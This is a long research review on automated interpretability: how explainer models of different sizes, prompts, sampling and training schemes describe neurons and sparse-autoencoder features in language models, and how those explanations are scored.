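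They selected neurons in three ways: at random, by the scores of GPT-4's explanations for the relevant concept, or by how well the neurons' activations matched the concept in the test sentences. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. For numbers, the neurons chosen by explanation did better than random ones, but still far worse than those chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best-matching activations accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so the relevant neurons existed, but the explanations mostly failed to identify them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Part of the failure may therefore come from using neurons as the unit of explanation, rather than from the explainer.

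### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison of explainers should test every explainer on the same features and excerpts, repeat the test with several draws, and report the paired differences with their standard errors. Controls would then help show whether the differences come from the explanations.

One check is to shuffle each explainer's explanations, so that every feature is scored with an explanation the same explainer wrote for another feature. Broad explanations, such as "common words in formal text", may score above chance even when shuffled. If a new explainer raises the shuffled and unshuffled scores by the same amount, its explanations score higher without matching their features any better. The gap between the two scores is therefore more informative than the unshuffled score alone.

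Chen removed the middle-token clue by using natural excerpts, which were 64-token passages of web text cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Predicting activity on the middle token then scored 0.003 in simulation, compared with 0.732 on Neuronpedia's excerpts. With the right explanations, Jev scored 0.331 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194. With shuffled ones, their scores fell to 0.013 and 0.019, so both scorers were clearly using the explanations. A researcher who builds such excerpts has to run the subject model with the special token that marks the start of a text. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when it was present.

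Cutting the excerpts differently doesn't remove the other clues. For fuzzing, Chen proposes copying the pattern of marks from an activating excerpt onto each inactive one, so that the scorer can't tell them apart by the marks alone, but hasn't yet built such a test. For simulation, it helps to report separately how well the predictions distinguish tokens within an excerpt. On the natural excerpts, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from distinguishing tokens within an excerpt, and only 0.045 from telling one excerpt from another. In both cases, the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation should appear beside the scorer's result.

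Natural text also rarely contains near misses like "2001" in Huang and colleagues' example, so researchers need to add text that fits the explanation but might not activate the feature.

Researchers could check whether a test detects small differences in quality by making some good explanations slightly worse and seeing whether their scores fall. For example, they could shorten "the word stop after a negation" to "the word stop". If the scores don't fall, a tie between two explainers on that test is weak evidence that their explanations are equally good.

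## How much can better prompts, sampling and training do for the same explainer?

Besides using a larger explainer, researchers can improve explanations by changing the exemplars or the prompt, generating many explanations and keeping the best, or training the explainer for the task. Some of these changes raise scores about as much as replacing an 8B model with a 70B one. In one study, trained 8B and 9B models outscored GPT-5 on most tests.

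### Exemplars and worked examples

Paulo and colleagues tried several changes with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. The table shows how much each change moved the median scores. Its first row shows the gain from using a larger explainer.

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B explainer to 70B explainer | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 10 exemplars to 40 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
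| Top exemplars to exemplars from the whole activation range | +0.04 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Adding activation strengths to the prompt | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Giving the 70B explainer 40 exemplars instead of 10 raises its fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, half the gain from replacing the 8B explainer with the 70B one. Using 60 brings no further improvement. With 10 exemplars, the 70B model scores 0.73 on fuzzing, 0.71 on detection and 0.64 on embedding. With the usual 40, the 8B model scores 0.70, 0.70 and 0.64. Thirty extra exemplars therefore let the 8B model nearly match the 70B model on detection and embedding, but not on fuzzing.

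Sampling exemplars from the whole activation range instead of only the top raises the fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77. One feature fires on "buffer" but also on "buff" and "Buffy". Given only the top excerpts, the explainer described buffers as things that separate or protect, and its explanation scored 0.80. Given the wider sample, it wrote an explanation that included the other words and scored 0.95. But a wider sample can also make the pattern harder to find. For a feature about food, it led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57, while the top excerpts led to one about food that scored 0.89.

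Part of the average gain comes from how the test is built, since its activating excerpts also cover the whole range of activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the most active excerpts would not show the effect.

Puri and colleagues made similar changes with their usual explainer. They also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
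|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B explainer to Llama 70B | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini explainer to GPT-4o | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| No worked examples to 20 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| 5 exemplars to 50 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt raises clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, twice the gain from using the larger Llama model. Five examples are enough to reach 0.60. The longer prompt raises the cost of explaining a thousand features from $2.13 with no examples to $5.09 with 20.

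In contrast, Choi and colleagues at Transluce found that one worked example led to higher simulation scores than several when GPT-4o mini explained 1,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They suspected that fewer examples make the explanations more varied, which helps when a researcher keeps the best of several explanations. But one example was also better when they took only one explanation, and they acknowledged that variety can't explain that. The two studies used different units, measures and worked examples, so it isn't clear which of these differences causes the disagreement.

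### A better prompt for a weaker and a stronger explainer

Unlike these tests, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, an older study by Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), tried the same changes with explainers of different ability. It compared five prompts on GPT-2 XL's neurons, using both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers.

OpenAI's original prompt puts each token on its own line, which makes the text hard to read. The four new prompts keep the excerpt as ordinary text. The most successful, called Summary, shows the excerpt and then lists its most active tokens. It uses an average of 959 tokens, compared with 2,338 for the original.

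| Measure | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, Summary | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random neurons | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| Simulation, more interpretable neurons | 0.242 | 0.293 | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 4.31 | 4.37 | 4.40 |
| Similarity to a known answer | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.856 | 0.866 |

The simulator was always a version of GPT-3.5. Five of the researchers gave the ratings without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. The last row is based on 19 artificial neurons that OpenAI designed to have a known answer. It shows how close the explanation's embedding is to the answer's embedding.

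On random neurons, the Summary prompt adds 0.029 to GPT-3.5's score. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 under the original prompt adds 0.025. In the human ratings, Summary closes 93% of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 itself gains almost nothing from the new prompt on either measure. The interaction between prompt and explainer on random neurons is therefore negative:

$$I=(S_{\text{GPT-4, new}}-S_{\text{GPT-4, old}})-(S_{\text{GPT-3.5, new}}-S_{\text{GPT-3.5, old}})\approx 0.003-0.029=-0.026$$

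A negative interaction means that a better prompt and a better explainer partly replace each other, perhaps because they prevent the same mistakes.

But GPT-4 may have had little room to show an improvement. Its explanations already averaged 4.37 out of 5 with the original prompt, and a weak simulator can hide the benefit of a better explanation. On the artificial neurons, where neither problem arises, the Summary prompt helps both explainers about equally and GPT-4 keeps its lead. The gains from Summary are little more than one standard error, so they're only weak evidence that the benefits of a better prompt and a more capable explainer are additive.

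The simulation tests also used different samples of neurons for the two explainers, which may be why GPT-3.5 does better than GPT-4 on the more interpretable neurons. Another possible reason is that the GPT-3.5 simulator works better with explanations in GPT-3.5's own wording.

Later results on prompt format are consistent with explainers doing better with readable text and benefiting slightly from activation values that don't interrupt it. Choi and colleagues found that marking the active tokens within the text led to better explanations than OpenAI's list of tokens and activations. Puri and colleagues found that numbers worked better than markers by 0.02 to 0.03 on SAE features, and described this as contradicting Choi and colleagues. However, they put the numbers after each sentence and left the sentence intact. Paulo and colleagues similarly gained 0.01 by adding activation strengths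 after each excerpt.

Asking the explainer to reason before answering has not helped in these studies. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 70B list some of the active words, look for patterns in the surrounding text and then form a hypothesis. This took much longer and did not raise any of the scores. Choi and colleagues got lower simulation scores when GPT-4o mini reasoned first, and again suspected a loss of variety. Neither explainer was trained to reason at length, so these results may not apply to models that are.

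### Keeping the best of many explanations

Choi and colleagues describe repeated sampling as their most effective way to improve explanations. In best-of-*k* sampling, the explainer writes *k* explanations for the same neuron, a simulator scores each one on separate excerpts, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. To make the candidates differ, they showed the explainer between 10 and 20 exemplars each time and varied the worked example.

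For one neuron, four of the five candidate explanations scored between 0.01 and 0.28. They mentioned technical terms, official documentation, capital letters and stability. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The explainer could find the pattern, but a researcher who sampled only one explanation would probably have missed it.

With untrained GPT-4o mini as the explainer, the average score of the best candidate followed a power law with an asymptote, a ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches. Such a curve has the form

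$$S(k)=S_\infty-a\,k^{-b}$$

where $S_\infty$ is the ceiling and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the data. If $b$ were 0.5, for example, it would take four times as many samples to halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. Choi and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 25 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 50. The first few extra samples help a lot, and later ones help less and less.

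The curve somewhat overstates the benefit because the researchers used the same excerpts to choose the best explanation and to report its score, which favors explanations that happen to suit those excerpts. When they tested 100 chosen explanations on new excerpts, the scores differed by 0.04 on average and were often slightly lower.

The number of attempts also matters for the comparison with a human expert, whose descriptions scored lower. The expert could check drafts against the simulator too, but wrote only about three per neuron, compared with 25 for the automated method.

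Explaining all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B this way cost about $0.046 per neuron. That paid for 50 explanations per neuron, 25 for its strongest positive activations and 25 for its strongest negative ones. About three quarters of the cost went to writing the explanations and the rest to scoring them.

A stronger explainer might have cost no more. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that an explanation from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 21 times as much as one from GPT-4o mini. One explanation from Claude would therefore have cost less than 25 from GPT-4o mini, even before the cost of scoring the 25 to choose among them. Choi and colleagues did not test which approach would have been better.

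### Training an explainer on the best explanations

Training can make good explanations more likely on the first attempt. Choi and colleagues took the best of 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to write them directly, a form of distillation. Without fine-tuning, the model would need about 150 samples to match the score that the fine-tuned model reaches with 50. The 150 figure is presumably extrapolated from the fitted curve, since the reported samples stop at 50.

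The distilled model's curve also levels off at a higher score. The untrained model would therefore need more than three times as many samples to match still higher scores, and no number of samples would be enough to match the highest ones.

The researchers then used explanations from the distilled GPT-4o mini to train Llama 3.1 8B, which scored slightly higher than its teacher. An 8-billion-parameter explainer can therefore do very well at this task after training. However, some of the improvement could come from the models fitting the simulator more closely, because its scores determined which explanations they learned from.

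### Can a model explain itself better than a stronger model can?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the subject model makes a better explainer than a more capable model. They inserted the feature's direction into the explainer's input in place of a token, and trained the explainer to explain the feature without any exemplars.

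The subject model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the training explanations came from Neuronpedia. If the explainer's internal vectors differed in length from the subject model's, a trained conversion step mapped the feature's direction to the explainer's vector length. The test covered 1,550 features not used in training. A language model judged how closely each new explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's, and a simulator scored each new explanation against the feature's activations.

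| Explainer | Agreement with Neuronpedia | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the subject model | 0.760 | 0.456 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.770 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.703 | 0.406 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion starting from random values | 0.639 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion trained beforehand | 0.741 | 0.452 |
| Neuronpedia's own explanations | 1.000 | 0.433 |

The results for SAE features only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that models explain themselves better than other models do, even more capable ones. The 70B model trailed the subject model by 0.12 on agreement when its conversion started from random values. When the researchers first trained the conversion to match the two models' activations, the gap shrank to 0.02 and the simulation scores were nearly equal. Most of the 70B model's disadvantage therefore came from the mismatch between the models' internal representations.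 Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, also did about as well as the subject model.

The subject model has a clearer advantage when the explainer describes a complete activation, a task none of the models had trained on. It scores 0.506 in simulation, compared with 0.338 for the 70B model even with the better conversion. The subject model also needs less training data. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, Llama 3.1 8B reaches 71% of its final agreement score, while Qwen3-8B reaches 35%.

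In this method, similarity to the subject model can matter more than general ability. The explainers never see any exemplars, so this doesn't mean an 8B model would match a 70B model at finding patterns in text.

### Learning from the subject model's activations

*SAEExplainer*, by He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), also gives the explainer a feature's direction instead of text, but doesn't rely only on existing explanations. Its explainers are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, and each explains features from its own base model.

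The researchers first train the explainer to imitate Neuronpedia's default explanations, which GPT-4o mini wrote. The explainer then writes six explanations for each new feature, and another model writes four texts from each explanation. The researchers run the subject model on these texts and record how strongly each one activates the feature. For each feature, they pair the explanation that led to the strongest activation with a less successful one and train the explainer to prefer the first. They repeat this process once.

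They then compared the trained explainers with Neuronpedia explanations by GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, did the evaluation, which covered 300 features in each of six layers and three measures:

- Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the explanation that activate the feature to more than half of its recorded maximum.
- The input score is the share of features for which texts meant to activate the feature do so more strongly than neutral ones.
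- The output score is the share of features for which a judge, given the explanation, can pick out the text that the subject model wrote with the feature turned up. Two alternatives come from other features, so guessing scores 33%.

The table shows averages over the six layers, in percent.

| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
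| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Trained explainers, 8B to 27B | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

Generative accuracy is 13 points higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o mini, and 21 points higher for the trained explainers. The trained explainers score higher than GPT-5 in 16 of the 18 combinations of layer and measure. On this evidence, training a small explainer can improve explanations more than moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.

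The feedback appears to account for nearly all of the improvement. On one Llama layer, the first round of feedback raised the input score by 20 points, and the second raised it further, to 68. So the score after imitation alone must have been below 48, slightly worse than the 49 of the GPT-4o mini explanations the model learned from.

Generative accuracy favours the trained explainers, though, because it closely resembles their reward. Both depend on whether texts written from an explanation activate the feature. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and evaluation, but an explanation that covers only one of a feature's triggers can still score well on both measures. One trained explainer described a feature as film titles that include the word "Hates". A text written from that explanation activated the feature at more than four times its recorded maximum, but this doesn't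 show whether the feature also responds to other things. The researchers saw signs of this trade-off when they sampled more candidates per feature, up to ten, because generative accuracy rose and the output score fell.

The size of the lead over GPT-5 is also uncertain. On the same Llama layer, the lead is 5.9 points of generative accuracy in the significance test, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 9.7. But GPT-5 scores 52.5 in that test and 54.5 in the main results, and using the higher score would reduce the lead to 3.9 points.

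### How far can procedure replace capability?

On the measures tested, a better procedure can make up for much of the difference between an 8B and a 70B explainer, and training can more than make up for the difference between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5. These studies don't show how much a strong explainer would gain from the same improvements. Lee and colleagues tested their prompts on both a weaker and a stronger explainer, but Paulo and colleagues varied the exemplars only for Llama 70B, and He and colleagues compared trained small models with GPT-5 explanations that had not been selected using activation feedback.

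Repeated sampling shows why the gains may not simply add up. Suppose an explainer finds a unit's pattern with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and the scorer always recognises the right explanation. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With one attempt, a weak explainer with $p=0.2$ succeeds 20% of the time and a strong one with $p=0.5$ succeeds 50% of the time. With 25 attempts, both succeed more than 99% of the time, so the stronger model's advantage almost disappears. But if the weak explainer can't find a pattern, $p$ is 0 and more sampling won't help. Capability would then matter most for the hardest units, and an average over all units could hide that.

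Other changes might help strong explainers more than weak ones, because a stronger model might keep improving with evidence that a weaker one can't use. Paulo and colleagues found no benefit from going beyond 40 exemplars, but they tested this only with Llama 70B, and they thought much longer excerpts would require either fewer of them or a much more powerful explainer. To find out, researchers would have to give explainers of several sizes the same choice of exemplars, number of attempts and feedback, and score the chosen explanations on new excerpts.

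## Does explanation quality still improve with frontier models?

The explainer models behind the claim of saturation are weak by today's standards. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a capability index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. On this index, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-4o 128.8, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 167.

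The tested range, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, spans only about 4 points, and GPT-6 Astra is another 37 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those 4 points are less than the uncertainty in some single scores. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, at 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. It also finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out within three months of that date, and neither is a reasoning model.

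This evidence doesn't show that newer models write better explanations. A 70B model may already find the pattern in forty short excerpts as well as a stronger model could. The 2024 results can't settle the question because nobody had a much stronger explainer to test.

### Explanations from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

The closest thing to a direct test is the comparison by He and colleagues of Neuronpedia explanations from GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, with the same evaluator throughout. GPT-5's average lead of 13 points over GPT-4o mini on generative accuracy hides a large difference between subject models, as these percentages show:

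| Subject model and layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 |

GPT-5 scores 18 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o mini on the first four layers. With 300 features per layer, that gap is far too large to be chance. On the two Gemma 2 27B layers, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini score the same on average.

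The SAE for Gemma 2 27B has 131,000 features, compared with 16,000 and 33,000 for the other two SAEs, so its features are probably narrower. But narrower features should give a precise explainer a larger advantage.

A difference in prompts is another possible explanation. He and colleagues trained their explainers to imitate GPT-4o mini's explanations, so the trained models' style probably reflects the style of those explanations. For Gemma 2 27B, the published examples begin "The neuron fires on" and often quote the words concerned. For the two smaller subject models, they are plain phrases, such as "technical terms related to Bluetooth Low Energy". GPT-4o mini may therefore have had a different, perhaps better, prompt for Gemma 2 27B. If the prompt was better, part of the 20-point lead on the other layers would come from it rather than from the stronger model. This is a guess, because He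 and colleagues don't report the prompts or exemplars behind the explanations they downloaded.

The comparison also omits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models at which explanation quality supposedly levelled off. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored only 0.03 higher than GPT-4o mini on clarity, which, like the measure used here, depends on text written from the explanation. If the gap between those two models is equally small in this comparison, most of the lead on the first four layers comes from improvement beyond GPT-4o. But the two measures differ so much that this is only suggestive.

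He and colleagues also had three human annotators use the explanations, each for 50 features. For each feature, the annotator read an explanation and two texts on similar subjects, then picked the text they thought would activate the feature. One text activated it strongly and the other didn't activate it at all. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average.

| Explainer | Average correct out of 50 |
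|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 |
| Trained explainers | 43.7 |

GPT-5's explanations beat guessing by twice as much as GPT-4o mini's, and Claude's beat it by even more, but the sample is small. Claude's advantage over GPT-4o mini is between two and four standard errors, depending on how independent the three annotators' answers were, and GPT-5's is between about 1.4 and 2.4. The result matters because no language model did the scoring and the wrong answers were plausible.

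Explanations can also be checked without a scorer or activations, by comparing them with the features' directions. He and colleagues took 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions. They then measured what share of these pairs were also among the 10% with the most similar explanations. If explanations were unrelated to directions, the share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for GPT-4o mini and 6.7% for Claude. Some of GPT-4o mini's explanations were so broad that they resembled each other even when the features were unrelated. For example, it described one feature as technical terms related to web development and design, and an unrelated one as technical terms related to databases and software development.

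*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used a single scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, to score several explainers on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. The explainers were Llama itself, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. Llama received 20 exemplars from across the activation range, whereas the other two models' explanations came from Neuronpedia and were based on different inputs. The experiment was meant to find faulty explanations, not to rank the explainers.

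No published comparison appears to have given GPT-5, or any model of similar or greater ability, the same prompt and exemplars as the 2024 explainers and scored them all the same way. The best available evidence suggests that explanations improved after GPT-4o mini, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from greater capability.

### Explainers that run experiments

*SAGE* instead has GPT-5 test its explanations with experiments. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts that activate a feature most and proposes four hypotheses about the feature. For each hypothesis, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, and the subject model processes it. Depending on the result, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries another sentence. The final explanation combines the accepted hypotheses. In the baseline, GPT-5 explains the feature in one attempt from exemplars from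 the same source, without experiments.

The test covered ten features in each of four layers in three subject models. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 with a single attempt to 0.59 with experiments. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score on held-out excerpts, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy improved in all twelve layers, while predictive accuracy improved in eleven and tied in one.

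GPT-5 wrote the explanations on both sides of the comparison, so the gap measures the value of experiments, not of a stronger model. The 0.29 gain in generative accuracy probably overstates that value, because the procedure keeps hypotheses that lead to activating sentences, and generative accuracy counts activating sentences. The gain was 0.07 in predictive accuracy, which is less similar to what the procedure selects for.

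Testing whether experiments help strong explainers more than weak ones requires running the same procedure with both. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) did this in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model wrote a first explanation from the top exemplars and then revised it up to four times. For each version, the procedure generated 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, and tested them on the subject model. It then ranked the versions using seven measures.

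| Explainer | Features | First explanation ranked best | A revision ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently beats a single attempt, but four of the five candidates are revisions, so a revision would rank best 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. Gemini's and Claude's revisions ranked best about that often. If some runs stopped early, the rate expected by chance would be a little lower. GPT-4o mini's first explanation ranked best nearly twice as often as expected by chance, so its revisions tended to be worse than the original. Its first revision ranked best for only 6% of features in one layer and 9% in the other, compared with about 25% for Gemini's.

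Marin-Llobet and Ferrando write that weaker models may fail to refine their hypotheses meaningfully, and the results for GPT-4o mini fit that. The results for the stronger models don't show that revising improved their explanations, perhaps because their first explanations left little to correct. Choosing the best of five explanations could still help, as it does with repeated sampling. The win rates only compare explanations from the same model, so they can't show whether Claude's are better than GPT-4o mini's.

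A proper comparison would not cost much. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that the full procedure with GPT-5.4 costs about 12 cents per feature, or $62 for 500 features.

### Four reasons why scores could level off

If the levelling off in 2024 was real, at least on fuzzing and detection, it could have several causes. The cause determines what researchers would have to change for a stronger explainer to score higher.

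| Possible cause | Change that should reveal a stronger explainer's advantage |
|---|---|
| The exemplars carry too little information | More or longer exemplars, or experiments on the subject model |
| The unit has no short description | None, as long as the unit and the length limit stay the same |
| The scorer can't use finer explanations | A stronger scorer for the same explanations and excerpts |
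| The test is too easy | Inactive excerpts that closely resemble the active ones |

Exemplars can mislead even a strong explainer when they contain too little information. In a single attempt, GPT-5 described one feature of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* tested the feature and found that it did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and the final explanation named only "can't".

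If all ten exemplars contained "can't", both descriptions fitted them. A careful reader might still have preferred the narrow one, because if the feature responded equally to five common contractions, the probability that ten randomly chosen examples would all contain "can't" is $(1/5)^{10}$, about one in ten million. But the exemplars with the highest activations aren't a random sample, and a feature that responded slightly more to "can't" than to the others could produce the same ten. Since the exemplars fit both cases, telling them apart requires new evidence, such as the feature's response to a single test sentence with "won't".

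In other cases, the explainer missed information that was available to it. GPT-4o mini described one Gemma 2 feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that informal French was the main cause of its activation. A more capable explainer could have noticed this without any experiment.

Paulo and colleagues found that 60 exemplars were no better than 40, but this does not rule out a lack of information as a cause. They tested this with random inactive excerpts, which may not reward the extra detail that more exemplars make possible. If a lack of information and an insensitive test are both holding scores down, adding exemplars alone may not raise them.

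With the same explainer and procedure, scores differ greatly between layers. GPT-5's single attempts reached a generative accuracy of 0.75 on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.09 on layer 23 of Qwen3-4B. Experiments raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.28. Ten features per layer is a small sample, but the differences are too large to be mostly chance. Some features are evidently hard to describe briefly even with a strong explainer and experiments, at least with this procedure.

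Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a feature for which the hypotheses never converged. "Coding snippets and equations" ranked first, with "terms related to medical research and methodologies" a close second. The procedure reports both in such cases. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, a stronger explainer gains little unless it is allowed to give a two-part answer.

Kim and colleagues built their system to separate hard features from poor explanations. A researcher compares a feature's activating excerpts with its three explanations. If the excerpts share a visible pattern that all three explanations omit, the researcher blames the explainers. If the excerpts share no visible pattern, the researcher labels the feature "noisy activation" and blames the SAE. A classifier then extends the labels to uninspected features. In the paper's example session, most of the provisional labels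 for badly explained features were "noisy activation".

That suggests the features are the obstacle, but provisional labels from one session are weak evidence. A feature also counts as noisy when people and three modest explainers see no pattern, so the label could include features with patterns that only a much better explainer would notice. Units with a known description, like the 19 artificial neurons that OpenAI designed, avoid this problem because a stronger explainer's failure on them couldn't be due to the lack of a pattern.

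A weak scorer can hide a better explainer's advantage. When the 8B Llama model did the scoring, most of the 70B explainer's lead on fuzzing disappeared. It is unknown whether a 70B scorer also hides part of a frontier explainer's lead.

When human annotators replaced Llama as the scorer, they gave more correct answers with the stronger models' explanations, as this account of the plateau predicts. This isn't proof, because the annotators' test was also harder than Llama's. We still need a test in which two or more scorers, one of them a frontier model, judge the same set of explanations from weak and strong explainers on identical excerpts.

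Delisle and Tan repeated their detection test with harder negatives, replacing random inactive excerpts with ones where the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. For a random sample of features from their standard GPT-2 SAE, with Qwen as explainer and Mistral as scorer, the AUC fell from 0.753 to 0.677, a loss of 30% of its margin over chance (0.5). All eight GPT-2 averages fell, by between 0.04 and 0.10.

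Random excerpts therefore make explanations look more precise than they are. This would explain the plateau only if harder negatives also widened the gap between better and worse explainers, and the evidence for that is mixed. With harder negatives, the difference between the two pairings of Qwen and Mistral shrank from 0.039 to 0.005 on the random sample of features, but grew from 0.195 to 0.218 on the features that mattered most to the model's predictions. The pairings differ in scorer as well as explainer, and neither model is clearly the better explainer, so these results don't properly test whether harder negatives widen the gap.

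Of the four causes, an easy test is the most likely reason for the tie between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B, though the evidence is indirect. GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3.3 70B was largest on clarity, which penalises explanations that leave out the context. Explainers' scores also differed widely on the annotators' test, which had plausible wrong answers. However, the tests that separated explainers better also involved other models and prompts. Clues like those Chen found in stored fuzzing items could shrink the gaps further if scorers followed them.

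### Do human explanations show how much room is left?

People's explanations outscored GPT-4's in 2023. In 2024, a human tied with Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on fuzzing but stayed ahead in simulation. In Transluce's test, experts scored lower than the best of 25 automated descriptions. These results don't establish that models caught up with people and then overtook them, or that there is little left to gain.

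The three results don't form a trend because the units, the simulators and the people all changed between tests. Repeated sampling may also have contributed as much to Transluce's win as the explainer did.

A human score is also a poor ceiling. If $S_{\max}$ is the score of the best possible short explanation of a unit, then

$$S_{\max}\ge\max(S_{\text{human}},\,S_{\text{model}})$$

When people's explanations score higher than a model's, better explanations than the model's must exist, unless the difference is noise. The 2023 and 2024 simulation results are therefore evidence that GPT-4's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations could be improved. The tie on fuzzing and the experts' lower scores than Transluce's method are not evidence that further improvement is impossible, because the people may not have found the best explanations.

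For newer models, the trained explainers of He and colleagues are a more useful benchmark than people. Their lead over Claude in the annotators' test could easily be chance, since the test covered only 50 features, but they also had the highest generative accuracy on all six layers. Although that measure resembles their training, the result shows that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often missed wordings that would have activated the feature more reliably. On this measure, neither model had reached the limit of what a short explanation can do.
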